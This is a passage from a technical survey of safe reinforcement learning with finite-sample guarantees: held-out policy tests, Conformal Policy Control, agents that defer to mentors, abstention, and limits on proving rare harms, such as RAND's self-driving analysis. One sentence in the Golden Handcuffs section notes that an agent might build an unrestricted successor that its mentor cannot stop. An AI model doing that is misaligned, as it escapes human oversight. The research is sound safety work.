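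Safe learning can lose a lot of reward when the margin $\xi$ is small. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for the single-decision problem, under which any safe algorithm can lose reward of order $1/\xi^2$. For a margin of 0.01, that is about 10,000 units, ignoring constants and logarithms.

An extension of the method handles tasks with several steps and very many states if the rewards, safety scores and transitions have a known linear structure. The best earlier method for this setting allowed some violations, and its computation grew like $K^H$ for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, which is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps. The new algorithm's computation grows only polynomially and doesn't depend on the number of states. "Safe in every episode" again refers to the expected total.

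### Releasing a policy only after a test

A more conservative approach is to keep using the old policy until there is enough evidence for a new one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015, and Thomas and colleagues developed it into a wider framework, Seldonian algorithms, in 2019. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) review both in *Conformal Policy Control*. The designer specifies a requirement, such as a probability of harm of at most 5%, and a failure probability δ.

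The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising policy and a held-out part to test it. A concentration bound gives an upper limit on the new policy's harm rate. If that limit is within the requirement, the algorithm releases the policy. Otherwise, it reports that it has found no solution. Testing on held-out data avoids the selection bias that misled the owner who opened only the shortcuts that had no collisions.

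Suppose a simulator can test the new policy directly, and harm occurs in 3% of test trips. With 2,000 trips and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.7%, so the policy fails. With 4,000 trips, the bound is 4.9%, so the policy passes.

Without a simulator, the test must use trips made under the old policy. The algorithm reweights each trip by how much more or less often the new policy would have made the same choice. If the old policy takes the short cut on 10% of trips and the new one would take it on 50%, each trip through the short cut counts five times. The weighted outcomes then range from 0 to 5, so under Hoeffding's inequality, the same precision requires 25 times as many trips, 100,000 instead of 4,000. If an episode contains ten such decisions, the weights multiply, and the episode can count almost ten million times.

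The algorithm deploys a new policy only after it passes the test, so it adds no unsafe opening phase of its own. But it may reject good policies for a very long time. An engineer who tests several policies also has to divide δ among the tests.

The test also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the data. Prinster and colleagues describe two extensions, from 2020 and 2022, that relax this assumption. One forecasts how conditions will change, and the other allows for a different mix of people after release.

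### Setting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

A Seldonian test can only accept or reject. Conformal Policy Control, the method that Prinster and colleagues propose, can deploy a restrained version of a policy that would be unsafe on its own. Let $\pi_0$ be the safe policy and $\pi$ the new one. The restrained policy chooses action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability proportional to

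$$\min\bigl(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\bigr).$$

A very small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the new one.

Suppose the safe policy takes the short cut on 10% of trips and the new one would take it on 80%. With β = 0.5, the capped values are 0.2 for the long route and 0.05 for the short cut, so the restrained policy takes the short cut on 20% of trips. With β = 2, it does so on half. The agent can carry this out without retraining either policy, by drawing actions from the new policy and rejecting some of them. With β = 0.5, it keeps every draw of the long route and one in sixteen draws of the short cut, so it needs four draws per trip on average.

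To choose β, the algorithm reweights the safe policy's record, as in the Seldonian test, and adds one imaginary trip with the worst possible outcome and the largest weight. It then raises β from its smallest value until the estimated risk would exceed the limit. It doesn't test larger values after that, because a more aggressive policy might pass by luck.

If 10% of trips through the short cut end in a collision and the long route is safe, the true risk under the safe policy is 1%. With a limit of 2%, an agent that knew these rates could take the short cut on 20% of trips. After 100 typical trips under the safe policy, including one collision, the algorithm allows the short cut on only 10.1% of trips, because the imaginary collision counts as much as the real one. After 1,000 trips with ten collisions, it allows 18.2%.

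The theorem bounds the average loss by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where α is the limit and $B$ now stands for the largest possible loss. The last factor, ε, measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record replaces another. With α = 0.2, $B = 1$ and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24, so the method can exceed its nominal limit. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, and the experiments use approximations.

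This guarantee, like that of ordinary conformal prediction, averages over situations and past records, so a 2% risk could mean that one unlucky deployment in 50 always does harm. A Seldonian guarantee instead limits the chance of releasing a policy that breaks the requirement.

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control in three settings:

- **Choosing training data.** A program picked ten further records, one at a time, to improve its predictions about a robot arm, aerofoil noise or medical expenses. Some records were "infeasible" by an artificial rule. The method kept the risk of choosing these at the 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was even lower than without the limit.
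- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a test problem that imitates protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. With control, the rate followed the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.
- **Searching a two-dimensional landscape.** The method kept violations well below a 40% limit at three settings of the search algorithm. The same algorithm without control exceeded the limit at all three, for similar or slightly lower reward.

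In a fourth experiment, they used a related method to remove doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. They set targets for the share of remaining claims that are false. This share can rise when the filter removes true claims. Across 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the method met the target on average over 25 random splits of the data and kept at least as many true claims as the two comparison methods.

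In the policy-control experiments, a violation wasted a trial or gave a noisier measurement, so limits of 20% to 60% make sense. A limit of one in a million would again require at least 999,999 earlier observations, because of the imaginary worst case.

### What each method needs and what it gives up

| Method | What the designer must know | If this is false | What the agent forgoes |
|---|---|---|---|
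| Safe-set expansion | A safe starting point and a maximum slope | A certified action can do harm without warning | Options near the limit or beyond a dangerous gap |
| Safe dynamics learning | A safe region, a controller for it and a bound on the dynamics | A plan that passes every check can crash | Plans without a guaranteed way back |
| Sampled models | A bound on the dynamics and a policy that is safe under every model it allows | Every sampled model may be wrong in the same dangerous way | Policies too close to the cost limit |
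| Fallback on a baseline | A safe policy, its margin and the linear structure | The baseline or a permitted policy can break the limit | Reward during the fallbacks, especially if the margin is small |
| Held-out test | A tolerable current policy and stable conditions | A policy can pass and then do harm under new conditions | Any improvement that the data can't yet prove |
| Conformal Policy Control | A safe policy, the probabilities of its actions and stable conditions | The average risk can exceed the limit | Most of the new policy's gains while data are scarce |

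Some of this knowledge is easier to check than the rest. A warehouse owner can estimate the safe policy's collision rate from its past trips, and Kitamura and colleagues note that an agent can estimate an unknown margin by running the baseline for a while. But no finite set of measurements can establish a maximum slope, because a sharp drop could occur between any two tested doses.

The slope assumption makes it possible to certify a dose that nobody has given. The held-out test and Conformal Policy Control don't need that assumption, but they can't extrapolate this way because they learn about a new policy by reweighting what the safe policy did. If the safe policy never enters the short cut, its record contains no trips through it to reweight, and Conformal Policy Control gives the short cut zero probability for every β.

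## What does asking a trusted mentor for help guarantee?

A robot can learn whether a short cut is safe without trying it, by asking someone who knows the building. Several theoretical agents similarly hand the decision to a mentor when they are unsure, and they ask less and less often as they learn. They don't need a safe policy of their own at the start, because the mentor supplies the safe behaviour.

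### Multiplying the chances of survival

Ordinary regret adds up losses, so many good steps can make up for a bad one, but nothing makes up for a catastrophe. The relevant measure is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the probabilities for each step. An agent with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe per step survives 1,000 steps with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To survive them with 97% probability, it has to reduce the risk per step to about 0.00003.

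Sublinear regret is therefore far too weak. Suppose an agent runs for $T$ steps and takes a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each one. The risks add up to $\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear, and the average risk tends to zero as $T$ grows. But with $T$ = 10,000, the risk per step is 1% and the chance of surviving the run is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$, and that chance shrinks further as $T$ grows.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define regret as a difference between two products:

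$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{agent's action}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The products are therefore correct even when the risks at different steps are related. Plaut and colleagues want $R_T$, not just $R_T/T$, to go to zero as $T$ grows. They also want the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

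The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. To use those actions in other situations, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor would take some action in situation $x'$, then taking that action in situation $x$ adds at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$ to the risk in $x$. For example, with $L$ = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the added risk is at most 0.002.

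### When asking isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret of any algorithm that asks for help at a vanishing share of steps tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof divides the interval into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other has a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at the edges. Either action can be the safe one in any section, so an answer from the mentor in one section gives no information about the others.

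For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L$ = 1, the wrong action has a risk of at most 0.00005, and 0.000025 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has no answer for at least 90% of the sections and has to guess there. Half of the guesses are wrong, which makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake is very unlikely to cause harm, but the chance of surviving them all is only about 0.001%.

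### Mentors that an agent can learn to predict

The proof needs mentors whose behaviour gets more intricate as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by excluding them. They assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that this class is simple in one of two senses:

- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, so a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes in predicting the mentor, whatever situations arise.
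- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations on which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. In this case the situations must also be spread out, with no small region too probable.

Suppose, for example, that the mentor takes the short cut whenever visibility is above some fixed level. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1.

The first of the algorithm's two parts is Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and draws one at random according to the weights. It consults the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have chosen a different action. This limits the *number* of steps at which the agent's action differs from the mentor's.

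The second part limits the *harm* of each mistake. Before the agent acts, it looks for the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is further away than some threshold, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it acts, and by local generalization the added risk is at most $L$ times the threshold.

With $n$ features describing each situation, the expected regret is at most of order

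$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the class and σ measures how spread out the situations are. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of steps at which the agent asks falls like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$.

### A total risk that falls as the run gets longer

A longer run can have a lower total risk because the designer fixes the horizon $T$ in advance and the algorithm's settings depend on it. With one feature, the distance threshold is 0.01 for a run of 1,000 steps and 0.0001 for a run of a million, so the agent with the longer run is more cautious from its first step. Within one run, the total risk can't fall if the mentor is perfect, because a risk already taken stays in the product.

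The bound holds for every $T$ and covers the whole run, with no burn-in period excluded, so it is a finite-sample guarantee in form. But it contains an unstated constant, as well as $L$ and σ, which may be unknown. If all three are 1 and there is one feature, the bound on regret is 0.69 for 1,000 steps, 0.14 for a million and 0.02 for a billion. With ten features, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the horizon passes $10^{41}$ steps, which is longer than any real run.

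### Traps and rewards

An agent needs to do useful work as well as survive, since a robot that never leaves its charging station also avoids collisions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with rewards, traps and infinitely many states, where the agent is never reset. Regret is now the expected reward that the mentor would have collected from the same starting point, minus what the agent collects.

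They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. An agent without help can only guess. If it goes to Hell and the mentor would have gone to Heaven, its regret is $T - 1$. The agent would still satisfy asymptotic optimality, because every action in Hell is equally good.

Local generalization now also applies to the next state. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states must be nearly the same as if it had taken the action the mentor would take in the agent's own state. Plaut and colleagues then prove that regret in reward is at most $T + 1$ times the bound on total added risk. Roughly, this is because a mistake can reduce reward by at most one unit at each later step. If the total added risk is small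 enough, the agent therefore also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with one feature and a million steps the total added risk is at most 3%, and the regret and the number of requests for help are each at most about 32,000. With ten features and the same number of steps, the bounds allow the agent to lose 53% of the maximum reward and to ask for help at 53% of the steps. Both percentages fall to 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when there are many features, and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

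They also remark that the agent doesn't need to know the horizon in advance if it uses the standard "doubling" trick, in which it plans for a short run and then repeatedly restarts with a horizon twice as long. This doesn't seem to preserve the guarantee. The agent behaves the same way in its first short run however long it continues afterwards, so any risk it takes there of falling into a trap doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. If it does fall into a trap, its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

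### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will nearly match its mentor. Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy, 2019) can find the best policy even if the mentor, called the "advisor", rarely follows it. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It uses Thompson sampling to choose a hypothesis and a plan, and drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. It takes an action itself only when it is confident enough that the advisor might take that action. Otherwise it delegates the action to the advisor.

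The advisor must never enter a trap or a "corrupt" state, in which the rewards or the advice are no longer reliable. It must also always have at least a small probability of taking the best action. Another version allows the advisor a small probability of disaster.

The agent can infer what the mentor might do in a state from what it has seen elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues describe the rule too narrowly when they say that the agent takes an action in a state only after the mentor has taken it there.

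Kosoy's regret bound applies at a given discount factor and covers the learning period, since it counts losses from the first step, including those from falling into traps. Near-optimality is guaranteed only in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, where the agent gives weight to an ever more distant future. A discount factor of 0.999 corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 steps. The further ahead the agent plans, the more confidence it needs before it acts alone. Plaut and colleagues object to the assumption of a finite state space, because an agent in the real world never meets exactly the same situation twice.

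Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues offer in response to their theorem about traps, can learn in any computable environment. It maximises expected reward most of the time and leaves all exploration to a mentor. Its probability of deferring at a given step is

$$\sum_{m \ge 1}\frac{A_m}{m(m+1)},$$

where $A_m$ measures how much Mentee expects to learn from $m$ steps of mentoring. To calculate it, Mentee takes the expected information gain per step, multiplies it by a constant η, caps the result at 1 and averages it over the latest $m$ steps. With η = 0.1, a single step that should yield 2 bits adds 0.1 to the probability. The formula considers mentoring of every length because some facts come to light only after a long sequence of actions. Boxed Myopic AI can use a simpler rule because it never plans beyond the current episode.

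Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor tends to zero, for the same reason that Inq's probability of exploring does. They also prove that, for any margin, the value of Mentee's policy eventually stays within that margin of the mentor's or above it. Both results hold with probability 1, but only in the limit.

The second result also compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current position, so it holds even if Mentee is in a trap where the mentor would do no better. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing a reward.

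In the simulated grid where the three asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps, Mentee's mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more on average over 20 simulations than the mentor or any of the other three agents. This shows that a mentor can be useful even if it is only good at avoiding danger. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the mentor is sometimes wrong about where the dangers are.

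### Making the agent afraid of novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to protect the agent while it is pursuing reward, too. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number unrelated to the earlier $L$. After a long period of good rewards, a change could gain the agent little but lose it a great deal.

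If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving a reward of $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)q$. When the best value it can expect falls to $-1$ or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to step in. Mentors also take over at random times to explore. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mentor has a 1% chance of taking over this way at the millionth step, and if it does, it acts for 23 steps.

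The prior covers all computable environments, so for any simple event that hasn't happened yet, it includes an environment that is identical to the real one until the event and gives a reward of −L at every step afterwards. The agent's experience is no evidence against this environment, since the two have been identical so far. Asymptotically optimal agents have to try everything because of a similar environment, in which the untried action leads to the maximum reward.

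Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$ such that, if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. This guarantee holds at every step from the first and has no failure probability, which makes it stronger in form than any other result for a mentored agent here. But the proof leaves $C$ unspecified, so a designer can't tell whether a particular $L$ is large enough. Every extra bit in the description of $E$ also doubles the required $L$. A disaster that takes 30 more bits to describe needs an $L$ about a billion times larger.

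The regret theorem holds for every $T$ and has explicit constants. It bounds the expected sum of the *squared* shortfalls against the best mentor by a quantity of order $T^{2/3}\log T$. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed $T$, and the bound is informative only once it is below $T$. With one mentor, $L$ = 999, a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior probability of $2^{-100}$ for the true environment, that happens after about $2 \times 10^{25}$ steps. The main terms grow with $L^2$, so raising $L$ to cover more disasters also weakens the performance guarantee.

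As with Mentee, the shortfall is measured from the agent's current position and excludes opportunities it has already lost. The other theorem provides the protection against traps. In the limit, the agent matches or outperforms every mentor almost all of the time.

The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it won't achieve anything that is simple to describe but beyond all the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. The agent is uncomputable, so any real version would be an approximation that the theorems don't cover.

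### How safe does the mentor have to be?

All these agents depend on the mentor for their safety, so one objection is that they only move the safety problem to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that even if the mentor's policy will eventually cause a catastrophe, their bounds limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

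This reply is reasonable for short runs, but the bounds are small only for long ones. A mentor with a 0.00003 risk of catastrophe per step has a 97% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but only about a one in ten trillion chance of surviving a million. An agent that matches this mentor over a million steps has almost no regret but is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For a 99% chance of surviving a million steps, the mentor's risk per step has to be about one in a hundred million, and few human experts could show that they meet this standard.

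The Golden Handcuffs guarantee is also vulnerable to a careless mentor. If $L$ is only just large enough to cover an event, the protection ends once any mentor has caused that event. If $L$ is instead 1,000 times the required minimum, the reward-maximising part can't cause the event until it has already happened 36 times.

### When nobody is available

An agent that asks rarely may still need a mentor who is always ready, because nobody knows when the next question will come. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where someone already works alongside the system, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot or a backup driver in an autonomous car. But as more systems are deployed, giving each one a supervisor may become impractical. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) therefore replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing.

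At each step, their agent either abstains and gets a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy and gets a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there. The agent always abstains in situations farther than $\log T$ from the familiar one. It divides the closer situations into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy is harmful there.

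Some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of the situations is infinite. But a cautious agent can also have high regret. Suppose every situation is at distance 1,000, $L$ is 1, and the run has 1,000 steps. Acting might always give a reward of 1 or always give a reward of −999. An agent that never acts may miss a total reward of 1,000, and one that acts even once may lose 999.

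Liaw and Plaut prove that regret is sublinear when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The bound holds for every run length $T$, up to a constant, but it is weak at practical run lengths. With one feature and the constants set to 1, its main term is 1.9 million after a million steps, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million.

The agent also takes larger risks as the horizon grows, unlike the agents with a mentor. With $L$ = 1, it stays within a distance of about 7 in a run of 1,000 steps, so it never risks a loss of 10. In a run of a million steps, it goes out to about 14 and may incur that loss repeatedly while it learns. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run in their model can make up for any loss, so no error is irreparable at every horizon. The product of survival chances was meant to remove that assumption when the loss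 is somebody's death. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it is for a robot at a crossing but not for an aircraft in flight.

### Situations that are new to the mentor too

The agent asks for help in situations that are unfamiliar to it, but this helps only if the mentor can handle those situations. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor has to start from whatever situation other policies have produced. For example, a pilot who never flies into storms may not know what to do if the agent hands over the controls in the middle of one.

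One reply is that the mentor needs to know only one safe thing to do, which is easier than recognising and blocking every dangerous action an agent might propose. Cohen and colleagues argue that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complex and unfamiliar, even if they cannot see the danger. The argument works best for dangers that people rarely approach by accident, and less well for emergencies in which the usual actions are harmful.

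Another reply, from work on delegative reinforcement learning, is to judge the advisor's actions by the advisor's own beliefs. The agent then does as well as possible according to those beliefs, so the advisor would consider building it the best strategy. But if the advisor is wrong about what is dangerous, the agent will be wrong too.

The agent must also notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between situations perfectly, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In their example, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look alike, but treating them alike is dangerous if the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm. They answer that a good description of the images would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. But a distance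 measure that separates the two spots already encodes the fact that the danger begins at 3 mm.

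## What do finite-sample guarantees cost, and when are they unavailable?

Every method that provides safety from the early steps relies on something the designer already knows, such as a maximum slope, a safe policy or a way to tell which situations are alike. Some knowledge of this kind is necessary because experience alone can't show which actions will remain safe. For example, an agent may have two actions, A and B, that are both harmless in its environment. For any number of steps $n$, there are two other environments that match this one exactly for the first $n$ steps, so the agent can't yet tell which one it is in. After that, A always does harm in one of them, and B always does harm in the other.

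The agent sees the same things in both environments for the first $n$ steps, so it chooses A at the next step with the same probability, $p$, in each. It does harm with probability $p$ in the first and $1-p$ in the second, and one of these probabilities is at least 1/2. Since $n$ can be any number, there is no time after which the agent is 99% likely to be safe in all such environments. With ten actions, nine of which turn harmful, the chance of harm at that step is at least 90% in one of the possible environments.

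Eventual safety is still easy in the two-action case, because an agent that never repeats a harmful action does harm at most once.

All these environments are computable, for the same reason as the imagined warehouse whose rewards change on the 21st trip. Writing down an $n$ of one million takes about 20 bits, so a prior that halves an environment's probability with every extra bit makes such a late change about a million times less probable than no change. A designer who trusts this prior can bound the average risk under it, but is then making an assumption about the world.

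Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no agent has a finite bound on its number of mistakes that holds with high probability in every computable environment. A mistake is a step at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the best attainable.

They do get a bound when the designer can list $N$ candidate environments, one of which is the true one. Whenever two candidates disagree enough about how much reward a plan would earn, their algorithm follows the plan for a while and compares the result with both predictions. It removes a candidate once the candidate's total error is too large to be bad luck. If γ is the discount factor, the number of mistakes is, up to logarithms, of order

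$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For 1,000 candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 100 million steps before multiplying by the theorem's constant factor, which is at least 65,536. Lattimore and colleagues also show that for some lists, every algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to $N$.

The bound extends to an infinite class if a finite list can approximate every environment in the class. No finite list can approximate all the environments that turn harmful after $n$ steps, because any two with different values of $n$ differ sharply at some point. If the designer knows that any change must come within the first 1,000 steps, a list of 2,001 candidates is enough.

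A bound on mistakes still does not limit harm. Like asymptotic optimality, it measures each mistake from the agent's current position, so an agent can keep its count low by entering a trap where no choice is better than any other. Lattimore and colleagues consider this a failure of the criterion.

### Why an average needs a known range

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved the statistical counterpart. Suppose a warehouse owner has seen 1,000 trips without damage and wants an upper bound on the average cost of damage per trip. A consultant offers a method that is supposedly right 95% of the time under any distribution of costs, and for this record it gives a bound of \$10.

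Suppose one trip in 100,000 causes a billion dollars of damage. The average cost is \$10,000 a trip, but there is a 99% chance that 1,000 trips show no damage. The consultant's bound is then wrong at least 99% of the time. Raising it to a million dollars doesn't help, because the rare loss could be larger still.

An interval that contains the true average with probability at least 95% under every distribution with a finite mean also contains any other given number, such as a trillion, with probability at least 95% (Chen 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). This still holds if the statistician decides after each observation whether to collect another. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expected length of such an interval is infinite whatever the distribution of the data.

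*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes one way to get a finite-sample guarantee, which is to assume that every outcome lies in a known finite range. A collision indicator is always 0 or 1, so the exact binomial bound can use a finite record to put an upper limit on the collision rate, though not on how severe a collision is.

To bound the average cost per trip, the owner needs to know the most an accident can cost, and the bound grows in proportion to that maximum. If no accident can cost more than \$10 million, 300 trips without damage give an upper bound of about \$99,000 a trip. Lowering the bound to \$1 takes about 30 million trips without damage.

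When the range of the data is known, confidence intervals can be valid at every sample size and still be asymptotically efficient. Romano and Wolf (2000) constructed such intervals in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*. Requiring validity at every sample size therefore loses little precision when data are plentiful, but in safety cases data are usually scarce.

A weaker assumption is that costs are never negative. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) uses this assumption to make finite-sample tests possible without a known maximum. Such tests can show that the average harm is above a given limit. If the average cost is at most \$1, a single trip costs \$20 or more with probability at most 1/20, so one such trip is evidence at the 5% level that the average is higher than \$1. But the tests can't show that the average is low, however many cheap trips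 are observed, because the assumption still allows a rare billion-dollar loss.

The data can't supply the missing assumption either. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) studies distributions in which extreme values are fairly common and finds that the difficulty depends on an "effective sample size". Nobody can learn this number from the data alone, and a valid confidence interval requires a known lower limit on it.

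### How many harmless trials does a rare harm take?

Solving the exact binomial bound for the number of trials gives the number of harmless ones needed to show with confidence $C$ that the risk is below $p$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of harm per trial is at most $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials without harm. For a limit of one in a million, that is about 3 million trials, or nearly six years for a robot that makes one trip a minute. If harm occurs once, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

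A system that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. A system with a true risk of one in two million, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without harm. To have a 95% chance of passing, its risk must be about one in 58 million. The test is demanding even for good systems because a single harmful event means failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The figure for deaths is from the report, and the other two follow from its formula.

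| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers couldn't establish the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone. By then, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with 11 crashes and no deaths.

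The time depends on the size of the fleet, and would be five months with 3,000 cars, but the required mileage is the same for any fleet. The formula can therefore still be used to work out what any later record can support. For example, a fleet with 100 million miles and no deaths could show with 95% confidence only that its death rate is at most 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate. The same record could support much stronger conclusions about injuries, which are about 70 times as common.

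Collecting the evidence also exposes people to the risk. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average over 275 million miles. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the precision depends on the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, at the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have to drive farther to reach the same precision, but would cause the same number of deaths in the process.

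Engineers update a large fleet's software while the cars are in use, and miles driven under an old version bound the risk of a new one only if the update hasn't increased the risk. That may be a reasonable assumption for a small change, but engineers can't use the formula to check it.

### The price of returning a policy with zero violations

Learning a safe policy takes more data than testing one, because the agent has to compare many actions in many states. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. Write $S$ for the number of states, $A$ for the number of actions and $H$ for the number of steps in an episode. If the returned policy may exceed the safety limit by up to ε, the number of episodes is of order

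$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number is of order

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy clears the limit.

For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and values of 0.1 for both ε and ζ, the first formula gives $10^7$ episodes and the second $10^{11}$. At one episode a minute, these would take 19 years and 190,000 years, respectively. Both figures are worst-case orders of magnitude that leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and a particular problem may need far fewer episodes.

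The factor of 10,000 arises because the algorithm's safety buffer has to be small. To keep the returned policy within the real limit, the algorithm aims for a limit that is stricter by Δ, which can reduce the reward by up to $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep that loss below ε/2, Δ has to be at most $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, which is 0.0005 in the example. The agent must therefore estimate costs to within about 0.0005 instead of 0.1, and the amount of data it needs grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

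No algorithm can avoid this extra data requirement in the worst case. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors and applies even to a learner with a simulator that can start from any state. If a small violation is allowed, however, learning a policy takes the same amount of data as learning with no safety constraint.

As with other PAC guarantees, "zero violation" covers only the policy the algorithm returns, not the ones it runs during those $10^{11}$ episodes. The returned policy is a random mixture of all the policies it ran, so some of its components may exceed the limit. The algorithm also takes ζ as input, so the designer has to know the margin beforehand.

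### Unknown machines that are already moving

Sometimes the difficulty is that the situation gets worse while the agent is still learning. An unstable machine, such as a drone in flight, doesn't stay where it is while the controller gathers data. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study this problem for machines that follow the rule

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

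Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers describing the machine's state, $u_t$ is the control and $w_t$ is an outside disturbance. The controller doesn't know the matrices $A$ and $B$, and it has only one run, with no simulator or resets.

For every controller, there is provably a machine on which the controller's regret is at least $2^{\Omega(\mathcal{L})}$. The size $\mathcal{L}$ includes the number of state variables and controls, and $\Omega(\mathcal{L})$ means at least some constant times $\mathcal{L}$. The bound holds even without disturbances and even if the controller chooses its controls at random.

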